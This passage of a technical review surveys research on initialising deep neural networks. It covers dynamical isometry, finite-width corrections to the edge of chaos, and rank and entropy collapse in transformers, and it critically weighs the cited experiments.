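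In these experiments, isometry lasted for some time after training began, but a small, nonzero q* preserved it later into training than the most isometric initialisation did. The same q* also gave the fastest learning and the best test accuracy. This limits the use of isometry as a score, because ranking these networks by how close their singular values are to 1 at initialisation would not pick the best one. A likely reason is that a network with q* near zero is almost linear. It preserves the similarities between inputs, but has to leave its linear range before it can do anything a linear network cannot.

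### Ten thousand layers

In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional tanh networks with up to 10,000 layers without residual connections or batch normalisation, which people had thought necessary at such depths.

A convolution is linear, so one can write it as a large matrix and require that matrix to be orthogonal. There is a procedure for drawing random convolutions with this property. A 4,000-layer network initialised this way passed 60% test accuracy on MNIST after one epoch and reached 95% after about seven. With Gaussian weights of the same variance, accuracy was still below 60% after about 60 epochs.

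However, orthogonality alone did not make very deep networks generalise. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell with depth even when training accuracy reached 100%. According to the theory, this may be because each layer averages the correlations between neighbouring positions in the image when the random weights are spread evenly over a filter. After many layers, only spatially uniform patterns survive.

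Their remedy, *Delta-Orthogonal* initialisation, sets every weight in the filter to zero except at the centre, where it places a random orthogonal matrix. At the start of training, each layer therefore mixes channels within each position but not across positions. Networks with 1,250 to 10,000 layers all learned in about the same number of epochs. The 10,000-layer network reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, whereas a 2,048-layer network with orthogonal weights spread evenly across the filter had reached only about 70% on CIFAR-10.

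The extra depth did not improve accuracy. Test performance levelled off somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers, and a 50-layer network that kept the images at full resolution reached 89.9%. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues concluded that residual connections and batch normalisation probably produce better models as well as making training possible.

### When depth goes to infinity

The 2017 calculation assumes that the signal has size q* in every layer. This assumption fails near the end of the edge of chaos, at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0. The fixed point there is q* = 0, and the signal approaches it so slowly that the change in its size matters at every depth. Combette and colleagues redid the calculation at this critical point, letting the width go to infinity first and then the depth.

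For tanh and a small signal q, each layer multiplies the signal size by about 1 − 2q. The mean squared slope, by which the layer multiplies the mean squared singular value, is also about 1 − 2q. The two therefore shrink together. For an input of small size q₀, adding up the effect over L layers gives

mean squared singular value ≈ 1 / (1 + 2q₀L)

As depth grows, this falls as 1/L, whether the weights are Gaussian or orthogonal. Combette and colleagues prove such a decay for a class of activation functions that includes tanh and sine. Dynamical isometry therefore fails in this limit even with orthogonal weights.

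The spread of the singular values still depends on the kind of weights. With orthogonal weights, the standard deviation of the squared singular values stays in proportion to their mean, so they all shrink at roughly the same rate. With Gaussian weights, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean grows as √L. Simulations of sine networks with 256 layers of 256 neurons showed both patterns. An earlier paper by the same group, *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network* (2025), found that the largest singular value, suitably normalised, stayed near 1 at every depth, although the network was not isometric. This is expected for independently drawn weights, because the mean squared singular value falls as 1/L while the ratio of the largest squared singular value to that mean grows in proportion to L.

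This is consistent with the 2017 result, which concerns a fixed depth. For a network of 200 layers, one can choose a small positive q* and scale the inputs to that size, which keeps the mean from falling near zero and the spread from growing large. Even at the critical point, the formula gives a mean of 0.83 after 200 layers if q₀ is 0.0005, but only 0.2 if q₀ is 0.01. If σ_w and σ_b stay fixed while the depth grows, however, the mean goes to zero at the critical point, and the spread grows without limit at every other point on the edge of chaos.

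Surprisingly, the NTK stays finite despite the loss of isometry. The kernel is a sum of one term per layer, and the term for layer l is the covariance of the two inputs in that layer, multiplied by the effect of all the layers above it. At the critical point, the covariance falls as 1/l. The effect of the layers above, measured by the average product of the Jacobians for the two inputs, is about l/L. Since l cancels in their product, every layer except the first few contributes about equally, and the sum of L terms settles at a finite value. This value is the correlation of the two inputs at the output, times a constant that depends on the activation function (1 for sine and 1/2 for tanh). The shrinking Jacobian therefore explains why the NTK becomes proportional to the output correlations.

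When the inputs are not too large, the correlations at the output are close to those at the input. The network then learns fastest along the main directions in which its data vary. This helps only on tasks where inputs with the same label are already similar.

These results change what one should measure, because a factor of 1/L common to all the squared singular values of J does not by itself raise the condition number κ of the NTK. A Jacobian score that requires singular values near 1 would therefore reject a network that, according to this theory, trains well. However, the theory requires a fixed kernel, and the supporting simulations used untrained networks, mostly with sine activations, so they do not show that networks with the 1/L factor train faster than the tuned ones of 2017.

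### Isometry in part of the space

People train plain ReLU networks even though these networks cannot satisfy full isometry. *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (Massucco, Murari and Schönlieb, 2025) proposes a weaker condition, under which the Jacobian should preserve lengths within some subspace of directions but may shrink everything else.

Each layer must have such a subspace, and the subspaces must match from layer to layer, which is what *persistent* means here. An orthogonal ReLU layer preserves lengths along the directions of its active neurons, but the next layer has different active neurons, so after many layers there may be no direction along which every layer preserves length.

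One way to achieve this is to draw a single orthogonal matrix Q and use it in every layer:

F(x) = Qᵀ ReLU(Qx)

When two such layers are stacked, the Qᵀ of the first cancels the Q of the second, and applying ReLU twice is the same as applying it once. A stack of 200 layers therefore starts out computing the same function as one layer. Training can then change all the weights freely.

With 64 neurons per layer on MNIST, the mean test accuracies over five runs were:

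| Layers | He rule | Independent orthogonal matrices | One shared orthogonal matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.4% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| 50 | 12.0% | 91.5% | 97.2% |
| 200 | 10.0% | 11.4% | 97.2% |

The shared matrix clearly makes 200 layers trainable, but the other two columns are poor controls. Each layer has two weight matrices but only one ReLU, so independent orthogonal matrices halve the squared signal at every layer, while the He rule, applied to both matrices, doubles it. Over 200 layers, either factor alone is enough to prevent training. A fairer test would scale the independent matrices so that χ₁ = 1, leaving the shared subspace as the only difference.

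Another experiment used 100-layer networks with the absolute value as the activation function. These networks still trained reliably when the preserved subspace had only one dimension out of 64, even though almost all information about the image was lost through the layers at initialisation. Apparently, gradients only needed to pass through one dimension at first for training to let them pass through others.

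Networks closer to isometry did not train better either. Massucco and colleagues also built residual ReLU layers of the form x − 2Bᵀ ReLU(Bx + b), with B orthogonal. These layers have slopes of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so all their singular values are exactly 1. At 200 layers, these networks reached about 83% on MNIST, compared with 97% for the plain networks that preserve lengths only in a subspace.

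Ordinary residual networks are not isometric at initialisation. *Transforming Rank* (2026) finds that the effective rank of the Jacobian, roughly the number of directions that still carry a significant share of the signal, declines through every residual block. How much of the rank remains depends on the size of each block's contribution, the initialisation, the width and the placement of the normalisation steps.

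## How finite width moves the edge of chaos

At infinite width, all random networks with the same σ_w and σ_b change the distance between two given inputs in the same way. In a finite layer, the averages over neurons fluctuate, so each layer multiplies the distance by a slightly different random factor. Caesar calculated how these factors build up with depth. At the infinite-width edge of chaos, the distance shrinks in most finite-width networks, so preserving it requires a larger weight variance.

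### A random walk from layer to layer

Let D be the squared distance per neuron between two nearby inputs in one particular network. Each layer multiplies D by

σ_w² × (1/N) Σⱼ φ′(zⱼ)² ηⱼ²

where ηⱼ is the difference between the two inputs at neuron j, scaled to variance 1. In an infinitely wide layer the average over neurons equals E[φ′²], and the factor is χ₁. With N neurons the average deviates from this value by a relative amount of order 1/√N.

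Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum, so ln D follows a random walk with one step per layer. The average step is called the *drift*.

Suppose each layer multiplies D by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the mean of D over many networks stays the same. But a network that receives equal numbers of both factors loses 1% every two layers, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After 100 layers, its D has fallen to 0.61 of the starting value. With 60 factors of 1.1, D ends at 4.5 times the starting value, and with 40 it ends at 0.08 times. The minority of networks in which D grows keep the mean at its starting value, although D shrinks in most networks.

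Caesar defines the finite-width edge of chaos as the setting where the drift is zero and the typical distance stays constant, because people usually train one network rather than the average of many. The same reasoning applies to different pairs of inputs in a single network. In a simulation of 1,000 tanh networks on the infinite-width edge, each with 200 layers of 64 neurons, the distance shrank for 93% of the pairs.

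### The size of the drift

To first order in 1/N, the drift is

ln χ₁ + a₁/N

where a₁ is a negative number that depends on the activation function and the signal size. Its main term comes from the logarithm. Write the average over neurons as its expected value times 1 + ε, where ε is a small random error with mean zero. Since ln(1 + ε) ≈ ε − ε²/2, the logarithm is lower on average by half the variance of ε. For a standard Gaussian variable E[η⁴] = 3, so this term contributes

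−½ (3E[φ′⁴] / E[φ′²]² − 1)

to a₁. The contribution is −1 for a linear network, −2.5 for ReLU and about −1.51 for the critical erf network of the earlier sections. For smooth nonlinear functions there are smaller terms as well, because the signal size fluctuates and the difference between the inputs partly aligns with the signal. They bring a₁ to −1.68 for the critical erf network.

With 100 layers of 64 neurons, this network typically shrinks a small squared distance to exp(−1.68 × 100/64), or about 7% of its starting value, even though χ₁ is exactly 1. The effect depends on the ratio of depth to width, so with 4,096 neurons per layer, the same 100 layers would shrink the squared distance only to about 96% of its starting value.

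Caesar tested the formula in simulations that are exact for Gaussian weights at any width. In tanh networks with 64 or 256 neurons per layer, the measured drift was within 2% of the prediction. The formula failed at width 16 when the signal was small, because the signal size then takes too many layers to settle.

### How far the edge moves

The drift is zero when ln χ₁ = −a₁/N, so χ₁ has to be slightly above 1. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05, the infinite-width edge is at σ_w² = 1.761, and a₁ is again about −1.68. Increasing σ_w² by a small amount Δ raises ln χ₁ directly by Δ/1.761, or 0.568Δ. But larger weights also enlarge the signal, and the lower average slope of tanh cancels more than half of that increase. About 0.212Δ remains. Setting this equal to 1.68/N gives

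Δ ≈ 7.9/N

At width 64 the formula predicts a shift of 0.12, and the simulations gave 0.14. The difference comes from higher powers of 1/N, which the formula leaves out. From width 256 upwards, the two agree within the statistical error.

Without biases the shift is much larger. The infinite-width edge lies at σ_w² = 1, and ln χ₁ grows only quadratically as σ_w² rises above 1, so the shift is of order 1/√N. The finite-width edge is at σ_w² = 1.31 for width 64 and 1.13 for width 256.

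Orthogonal weights cut the shift to about a quarter of its size at σ_b² = 0.05, because they leave the activation function as the only source of fluctuations in the distance. This supports the earlier suggestion that part of the advantage of orthogonal networks comes from smaller fluctuations at finite width.

### The same walk for gradients

Backpropagation applies the transpose of the Jacobian, which has the same singular values. For an error signal that starts in a random direction, the change in squared length therefore has exactly the same distribution as the change in squared distance between two nearby inputs. This holds without Schoenholz and colleagues' assumption that the backward pass uses weights independent of the forward pass.

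Caesar measured gradients in tanh networks of width 64 with σ_b² = 0.05. The median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 of its value at the output on the infinite-width edge, and 0.83 on the corrected edge. The mean on the infinite-width edge was 1.6, about twenty times the median, so anyone looking only at the mean would have concluded that gradients were growing.

A real error signal depends on the network's outputs, so its direction is not strictly random, but this made almost no difference. With the gradient of an ordinary classification loss on MNIST images, the medians were 0.08 and 0.81.

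### Why calculations and simulations disagreed

Earlier calculations found no shift in the critical point. Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *The edge of chaos*, expanded the behaviour of random networks in powers of depth divided by width. They expected finite width to move the critical point, but it appeared unchanged. They warned that this conclusion "should however be regarded with skepticism", because their theory breaks down at the critical point. Terin (2025), in *Gauge-covariant stochastic neural fields*, used a different field theory and also found the critical condition unchanged to the order considered.

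In simulations of tanh networks, Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023) measured the growth rate of small differences, as described in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*. In narrow networks the rate stayed negative at every weight variance they tried, so these networks never became chaotic. It turned positive only in wider networks, near the predicted critical point. Recurrent networks behave similarly. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports that their median growth rate rises with size and that many small ones have no chaotic regime.

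Caesar's explanation starts from the fact that the calculations average over networks, whereas the simulations follow individual ones. In the tanh example above, the variance of ln D grows by about 4/N per layer. If ln D is roughly Gaussian, the mean of D grows at the drift of ln D plus half this variance, which is (−1.68 + 2.00)/N = +0.32/N. On the infinite-width edge, the mean distance therefore grows while the typical distance shrinks, so keeping the mean constant would require a slightly smaller weight variance.

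This alone doesn't explain why the calculations found no shift, since the critical point for the mean moves too. The other reason is that they expand the growth factor exp(cL/N) as 1 + cL/N + … and keep only the first correction. This gives a slightly different signal size, and the change in the growth rate becomes apparent only when the depth is comparable to the width.

Terin also reports simulations in which finite networks follow the infinite-width threshold. A shift of 7.9/N is easy to miss in wide networks because it is only 0.008 at width 1,000.

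Tamai and colleagues found that, on the infinite-width edge, the mean of 1 − c over many networks decays faster than the theory predicts, and they fitted the extra decay with a rate μ/N. This looks harder to reconcile with a growing mean, but their two inputs started out orthogonal. A distance that starts large can't grow much, so the few networks in which it grows can't keep the mean up as they do when it starts small. In Caesar's simulations of inputs that start far apart, the mean also decays faster than the theory predicts, and the typical value decays faster still.

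From their fit, Tamai and colleagues derived a rule of thumb that a network with L layers should be at least μL neurons wide for the infinite-width theory to work reasonably well. They found μ ≈ 0.66 for one tanh setting, so a 100-layer network would need only 66 neurons per layer. But in a network with that ratio of width to depth, the drift typically shrinks small squared distances more than tenfold, so the rule is too lenient for predicting what happens in an individual network.

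### Crinit

Even after correcting the edge for width, ξ_c cannot determine which point on it to use. Caesar sent 128 pairs of inputs with different similarities through the same tanh network and estimated how much information the output similarities contained about the input similarities. Increasing q* did not reduce this information at first. The loss began when the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of 1 − c had shrunk by a factor of about e.

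*Crinit*, the resulting initialisation rule, uses the largest q* that stays within this limit. For tanh this is 0.31 with 32 layers and 0.14 with 96, and in very deep networks it falls as 1/√L. The variances are then

σ_w² = exp(−a₁/N) / E[φ′²],  σ_b² = q* − σ_w² E[φ²]

If the second formula gives a negative number, Crinit sets the biases to zero and uses the finite-width edge for zero bias. It also scales the first layer's weights so that the signal starts at q*. For ReLU-type networks, it uses a *leaky ReLU*, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope α instead of replacing them with zero. It chooses α according to the depth.

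Caesar tested the rule on MNIST with networks of width 64, without normalisation or residual connections. A pilot run chose one of three learning rates for each rule and depth, and 100 new networks then trained for two epochs. The mean test accuracies were:

| Initialisation | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, σ_w² = 1 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| tanh, He rule | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| tanh, infinite-width edge with Crinit's depth rule | 95.1% | 89.3% |
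| tanh, Crinit | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| tanh, orthogonal weights, σ_w² = 1 | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| tanh, orthogonal weights, Crinit | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| ReLU, He rule | 91.0% | 49.1% |
| leaky ReLU, Crinit | 94.0% | 92.5% |

(The last figure leaves out 21 networks that diverged. At a third of the learning rate none diverged, and accuracy was 91.1%.)

Crinit clearly beats the standard rules at 96 layers, but the finite-width correction contributes very little. The third row uses the same depth rule and first-layer treatment without the correction, and its accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from Crinit's. Caesar repeated this comparison at 32 layers with 1,000 pairs of networks. The accuracies were 95.15% and 95.14%, although Crinit reached 85% training accuracy in 4% fewer steps. Orthogonal weights helped the deep tanh networks much more than the finite-width correction did.

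The correction should matter more in narrower networks. At width 32 with 32 layers, it again left accuracy unchanged and reduced the number of steps by 11%. With 96 layers, Crinit reached 66.0% for tanh, against 68.4% without the correction, a difference that is also within the error. At this width and depth, a tanh network has no good setting. It shrinks distances too much without the correction, and with it the signal is so large that it compresses the differences in similarity. The leaky ReLU version still reached 89.4%, excluding the 22 networks that diverged.

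### Against tuned rules

The comparison on Fashion-MNIST was more demanding. Caesar used a validation set to tune the learning rate of every rule, and also the weight variance or slope of the standard rules. The twelve comparisons covered three families of networks (tanh with Gaussian weights, tanh with orthogonal weights, and ReLU types), two depths, and training for two or ten epochs. Crinit beat the standard rules at their usual variances in all twelve. Against the tuned versions, it won eight and tied four. After ten epochs, Gaussian tanh networks with 96 layers reached 77.0% accuracy with the best standard rule, 84.0% with the tuned one and 86.0% with Crinit. The infinite-width edge with Crinit's depth rule and first layer reached 86.1%.

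Most of Crinit's advantage over the tuned rules came from its first layer. With the standard first layer, Crinit won two comparisons, tied nine and lost one. The tuned tanh rule reached 85.9% in the 96-layer test when it used Crinit's first layer.

Crinit's first-layer weights are two to three times smaller than standard ones. Gradient descent does not scale its steps to the size of the weights, so each step changes these weights by a larger proportion. Shrinking the inputs instead gives the same starting signal without this effect, and Crinit's advantage then disappeared. Its first layer therefore works largely like a higher learning rate for that layer, so an initialisation rule can perform better for reasons unrelated to signal propagation.

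Crinit does provide a good setting without a search, whereas the tuning took about 2,000 pilot networks for each depth. For Gaussian tanh networks without biases, the best weight variances found by the search were 1.19 and 1.41, on either side of the predicted finite-width edge at 1.31. The grid was too coarse to test that prediction closely, but the results favour the corrected edge over σ_w² = 1.

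All the trained networks were fully connected, had at most 64 neurons per layer, and classified small greyscale images. Nobody has shown that the correction improves training in the much wider networks people normally use, where the shift is far smaller. Convolutions and residual connections would require new formulas. The experiments also leave out normalisation, which could make much of the correction unnecessary.

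### Lyapunov initialisation

Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, apply the same idea to the size of a single signal in leaky ReLU networks without biases. They keep the width fixed and let the depth go to infinity, the reverse of mean-field theory. The logarithm of the signal's length, divided by the number of layers, then converges to a fixed number called the *Lyapunov exponent*. They prove this and give an exact formula for the exponent. For wide layers with Gaussian weights it is close to

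½ ln(σ_w²(1 + α²)/2) − C/(4N), where C = (5 − 2α² + 5α⁴) / (1 + α²)²

The He rule for leaky ReLU makes the first term zero, so the exponent is negative and the signal typically shrinks. *Lyapunov initialisation* increases the weight variance until the exponent is zero. The correction matters mainly in narrow networks. With α = 0.1, the exponent under the He rule is −0.82 at width 2, −0.02 at width 64 and −0.001 at width 1,024.

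Kogler and colleagues tested this on MNIST using networks with 100 layers of only 10 neurons each. In such a network, the He rule typically shrinks the signal by a factor of nearly two million. Lyapunov initialisation prevents this by raising σ_w² from 1.98 to 2.64. In 100 runs per method, with tuned learning rates, each network either failed completely or succeeded, usually with more than 85% accuracy, and Lyapunov initialisation made success much more likely.

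Even when the exponent is zero, the signal size varies between networks, and the spread of its logarithm grows as √L. A second version of the method therefore draws about √L candidate networks and keeps the one whose output length is closest to 1. On MNIST this helped only in the early epochs. It helped more when 60-layer networks of width 2 had to learn a polynomial. After 10,000 steps on that task, the median loss with orthogonal weights was 0.10 with this selection and 0.35 without it, compared with 3.18 for the He rule, which is about the loss of a network that always outputs zero. These medians cover only the best 80 of 100 runs for each method, so they omit many of the failures.

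Preserving the size of one signal does not keep two inputs apart, because the weight variance does not affect the angles between signals in ReLU-type networks without biases. In Caesar's MNIST tests, a ReLU network with the size-preserving weight variance reached 48.0% at width 64 and 96 layers, no better than the He rule's 49.1%. Changing the slope of Crinit's leaky ReLU to 0.74 made such networks trainable. These results are consistent with the success at width 10, because the He rule still leaves about 15% of the signal's length after 96 layers at width 64, where lost signal size is a much smaller problem than the loss of differences between inputs.

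## Predicting which transformers will train

The networks in Caesar's tests were plain stacks of layers, without normalisation or residual connections. Transformers have both, and they also mix information between different parts of the same input, so a theory of how they train has to account for all three.

A transformer splits its input into n *tokens*, such as words or patches of an image, and represents each token by a vector x of d numbers. *Self-attention* lets every token collect information from the others. Three weight matrices turn each vector into a query Qx, a key Kx and a value Vx. The score aᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ)/√d measures how well the query of token i matches the key of token j. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

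pᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aᵢₖ)

The output for token i is the weighted average Σⱼ pᵢⱼ Vxⱼ. A small fully connected network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token separately.

*Skip connections*, called residual connections in the first section, carry a running sum for each token up through the layers. Every attention or MLP block adds its output to this sum.

*Layer normalisation* rescales each token's vector separately. In the Post-LN design, it acts on the running sum after every addition. In the Pre-LN design, which most language models now use, it acts only on the copy that enters each block, so the running sum can grow.

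### Two ways for attention to fail

The theory of fully connected networks compares two separate inputs. A transformer must also keep the tokens within one input distinct, because it usually needs a different output at each position. Here, the correlation c measures the similarity between two tokens of the same sequence. The MLP changes c much as a fully connected network does, because it applies the same weights to every token. Attention, which fully connected networks lack, increases c because it averages tokens, and the averages resemble each other more than the original tokens do.

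If c approaches 1 for every pair, the matrix of token vectors approaches rank 1, which is called *rank collapse*. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues showed in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) that rank collapse at initialisation hinders training. A weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector whatever the weights, so changing the queries and keys doesn't change the output, and their gradients vanish. Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues describe in *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) tokens that become almost identical after just 12 layers.

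The opposite failure is *entropy collapse*, in which each token gives nearly all its attention to one or a few others. The entropy of the attention weights, −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ, is ln n when attention is uniform over n tokens and falls towards 0 as attention concentrates. Training becomes unstable because a small change in the network's parameters can switch a token's attention from one token to another.

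In *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025, revised 2026) explain both failures with one theory that covers attention, layer normalisation, skip connections and the MLP.

### Attention scores as random energies

Softmax is the difficult part, because the same random scores appear in both its numerator and its denominator. Giorlandino and Goldt solve this with the *random energy model*, which describes a system in statistical physics with many states whose energies are random and independent. An attention weight has the same formula as the probability of finding the system in a given state, with scores in place of negative energies. Larger scores correspond to a lower temperature, and below a critical temperature the system freezes into a few states.

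The critical value follows from a short calculation. Suppose the scores of one token are Gaussian with variance v. The number of other tokens with a score near a is proportional to n exp(−a²/2v), and each has a weight proportional to exp(a). The product is largest at a = v, so tokens with scores near v receive most of the attention. But the highest of n scores is only about √(2v ln n). If v is below that, many tokens share the attention. If v is above it, no token has such a score, and the few with the highest scores take most of the weight. The two are equal at

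v = 2 ln n

For 256 tokens, the threshold is about 11. If the query and key weights have variance 1/d, which is the Glorot rule for square matrices, v is 1 for unrelated tokens, far below the threshold. Tokens that are already similar have similar scores, which multiplies v by 1 − c. So once tokens have almost collapsed, attention is nearly uniform even if the query and key weights are large.

Below the threshold, attention averages over many tokens and pushes the network towards rank collapse. Above it, attention preserves the differences between tokens but undergoes entropy collapse. Using larger query and key weights to prevent rank collapse is therefore risky. Kedia and colleagues report that the large query and key weights of Noci and colleagues made transformers with 96 and 192 layers diverge. In another test, they found that doubling the Glorot values for queries and keys increased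 the gradients 10,000-fold over 192 layers. If both standard deviations double, the scores become four times as large and v rises from 1 to 16, which is above the threshold for any sequence of fewer than about 3,000 unrelated tokens.

### How strong the skip connection has to be

The alternative is to stay below the threshold and rely on the skip connection to preserve the differences. Giorlandino and Goldt calculate the critical strength required of this connection. A simplified version without the MLP shows why that strength depends on depth.

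Take a long sequence of normalised tokens, any two of which have correlation c. Nearly uniform attention gives every token the same output, the average token, whose squared size is c. If the skip connection multiplies the input by γ before the addition, the squared size of each token becomes γ² + c, and the product of two tokens becomes γ²c + c. (The random matrix V makes the attention output uncorrelated with the input, so there are no cross terms.) After normalisation, the ratio c/(1 − c) has grown by a factor of

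1 + 1/γ²

In a Post-LN transformer this factor applies at every layer, so with γ = 1 the ratio doubles at each layer. To keep the ratio from growing too large over L layers, γ² has to increase in proportion to L.

Pre-LN, by contrast, does not rescale the running sum, so with γ = 1 each layer adds c both to the squared size of the tokens and to their product. The gap between these two quantities stays the same while both grow, so 1 − c falls as 1/l.

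For tokens that start with a correlation of 0.1, the formulas give:

| Layers | 1 − c in Post-LN, γ = 1 | 1 − c in Pre-LN, γ = 1 | γ that keeps c below 0.9 in Post-LN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.017 | 3.6 |
| 240 | 5 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.004 | 7.4 |

At 60 layers, the tokens of the Post-LN network are identical to within ordinary computer precision, while those of the Pre-LN network still differ. Moving the normalisation step therefore removes much of the need for careful initialisation.

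### The trainability diagram

Giorlandino and Goldt use their theory in a simple algorithm that draws a *trainability diagram*, a map of the starting values from which a given transformer should train. In outline, such a calculation has three steps.

1. Fix the depth, the length of the sequences and the correlation between tokens at the input.
2. For each combination of query-key scale and skip strength, update the size and correlation of the tokens layer by layer.
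3. Rule out the combinations where c comes too close to 1 (rank collapse) or where v exceeds the threshold (entropy collapse).

The remaining region is the prediction. It requires no training, whereas checking a single point of the diagram takes a full training run.

Giorlandino and Goldt tested the diagram on a 60-layer version of BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words, and report that it identifies the correct starting values. The depth makes this a hard test, since the table above suggests that small errors in the skip strength become very large. But the training text was much less demanding. It came from TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple language, so the result is weak evidence of how a large language model would behave after a long training run on ordinary text.

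### Tokens as interacting particles

Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024) had already made predictions of this kind in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*. They treat the n tokens as particles moving through d-dimensional space, with layers as time steps. For simplicity, they assume that all tokens have the same squared length and all pairs the same correlation, so two numbers describe the whole sequence. Real tokens are less regular, but when the researchers sent two clusters of tokens through a random transformer, the distinction between the clusters faded with depth, which supports the assumption for deep networks.

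In each layer, attention pulls the tokens together, and a tanh MLP with large enough weights pushes them apart. Cowsik and colleagues multiply the output of each block by α and the skip connection by √(1 − α²). With α² = 1/8, the tokens collapsed onto a line when σ_w was below about 2 and settled at equal angles to one another when it was above that. These two outcomes correspond to the ordered and chaotic phases of fully connected networks, with tokens in place of inputs.

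Two exponents describe how far a network is from the boundaries between phases. The *angle exponent* applies to nearly identical tokens,

λ_a = ln[(1 − c′) / (1 − c)]

where c′ is their correlation one layer later. A negative value means collapse and a positive one chaos. With λ_a = −0.1, for example, 1 − c falls to 20% of its value over 16 layers but to 0.005% over 100. When λ_a is 0, it falls only as 1/L. The *gradient exponent* λ_g is the rate at which the squared size of the Jacobian grows per layer, as exp(λ_g L).

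In a fully connected network, both exponents change sign at the same point, χ₁ = 1, but in a transformer they change sign at different points because attention shrinks the differences between tokens and passes on any shift that all tokens share. Gradients include the shared shift, so they can explode at settings where the differences between tokens hold steady. A transformer therefore has four phases, one for each combination of collapse or chaos with vanishing or exploding gradients.

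The lines λ_a = 0 and λ_g = 0 converge at small α, where each block barely changes its input. Cowsik and colleagues note that λ_a is close to 0 there, which explains why the common choice of α near 1/√L works. It also means that deeper networks need a smaller α to satisfy both conditions.

### How well the two exponents predicted test loss

To test the theory, Cowsik and colleagues trained image transformers with 16 layers and a width of only 64 on Food-101, a set of food photographs in 101 categories. They varied α from near 0 to 0.95 and σ_w from 0.2 to 4, and trained each network for 15 epochs with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0003.

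The lowest test loss any network reached rose steadily as either exponent moved away from 0. Some networks with only one exponent near 0 still had a high loss. Cowsik and colleagues then fitted the test loss to the larger of |λ_a| and |λ_g|, after multiplying each by a fitted weight. They call the fit excellent but give no correlation figure. As this combined score increased, the loss rose until it reached 4.6, the value for random guessing among 101 categories. They conclude that λ_a = λ_g = 0 is necessary and sufficient for a low final loss.

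The experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that the loss depends on all the starting settings mainly through the two exponents. They varied only two settings, α and σ_w, so almost any two numbers calculated from them would have been enough to identify each network. The evidence for the conclusion is the shape of the relationship, with the lowest losses where both exponents are near 0. But this comes from one small architecture, one dataset and one learning rate, and they chose the formula's weights using the same runs whose loss it matched.

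Cowsik and colleagues did not train a language model. Transformers that generate text use *causal* attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the assumption that all tokens are alike no longer holds. The team measured both exponents numerically in random causal transformers. Both were larger than before, so the boundaries moved to smaller α and σ_w, but their general arrangement stayed the same.

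### The disputed approximation

Giorlandino and Goldt object to how Cowsik and colleagues handle softmax. To calculate the average product of two attention weights, Cowsik and colleagues average the numerator and denominator separately, as if they were uncorrelated and the denominator hardly varied. This is reasonable when many tokens contribute to the sum, but not when one large score dominates, because that score appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

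The error affects where attention starts to concentrate. For unrelated tokens of squared length d, the formula of Cowsik and colleagues gives an attention output with a squared length of

d / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−v))

This is small when attention averages over many tokens and close to d when it picks out one. The change comes at v ≈ ln n, half the threshold in the random energy model. For 256 tokens, the two thresholds are about 5.5 and 11. Between them, the approximate formula predicts sharp attention, although in long sequences attention would still be spread over many tokens.

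This criticism applies less to the two exponents, because Cowsik and colleagues calculate them where all tokens are nearly identical. The approximation becomes exact there, since every term in the sum is equal. Their simulations with 256 tokens also closely followed the predicted lengths and angles through 16 layers. The exact treatment matters most for choosing the scale of the queries and keys, and their training experiment did not vary that scale.

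### Do standard transformers need these predictions?

Most people who train a transformer never calculate any of this. They use Pre-LN and skip connections, start with small learning rates (warm-up), and often follow a rule that adjusts the initialisation and learning rate to the width. If these practices already keep the network trainable, correctly predicting that it will train doesn't help them.

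At ordinary depths the objection is largely right. Kedia and colleagues derived formulas for how each part of a transformer changes the size and correlation of signals and gradients. From them they built *DeepScaleLM*, an initialisation under which every block starts with an output variance of 1. It then multiplies the variance of each block's contribution by 2/N, where N is the number of layers, and that of the skip connection by 1 − 2/N. This follows the same rule as above, with a skip strength that grows as the square root of depth. In GPT-style Pre-LN language models of unchanged shape, it reduced perplexity only from 11.6 to 11.5 with 12 layers, and from 10.4 to 10.2 with 24. (Perplexity is the exponential of the test loss, so lower is better.)

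A bad measurement at initialisation does not always mean failure, either. *Transforming Rank* found that the effective rank of the representations in random residual ReLU networks with Pre-Norm collapsed with depth at every width tested. This happens because ReLU outputs have a positive mean, which adds up in the running sum until it dominates. Subtracting the mean at the input of each block slowed the collapse, but only subtracting it at the output prevented it. Pre-Norm networks still train, so a falling rank does not by itself show that training will fail.

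A network can pass every test at initialisation and still collapse later. *Force without transmission* (2026) drove small Pre-LN language models with 12 and 24 layers into rank collapse during training, using five random seeds per depth and then five new ones in a replication. None of the extra losses applied to the representation restored the collapsed networks. The models had only about 10 million parameters and the collapse was artificial, but the result suggests that preventing collapse is more useful than trying to repair it. Normalising the queries and keys prevents the other failure, entropy collapse, throughout training by limiting the size of the attention scores.

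The objection is weaker for very deep networks. µP is a rule for carrying settings over from narrow networks to wide ones, and it does not control effects that build up over depth. When Kedia and colleagues tried it on Post-LN models with 96 and 192 layers, both diverged. Initialising the output layers to zero prevented the divergence but gave worse results than their own method.

### Very deep language models

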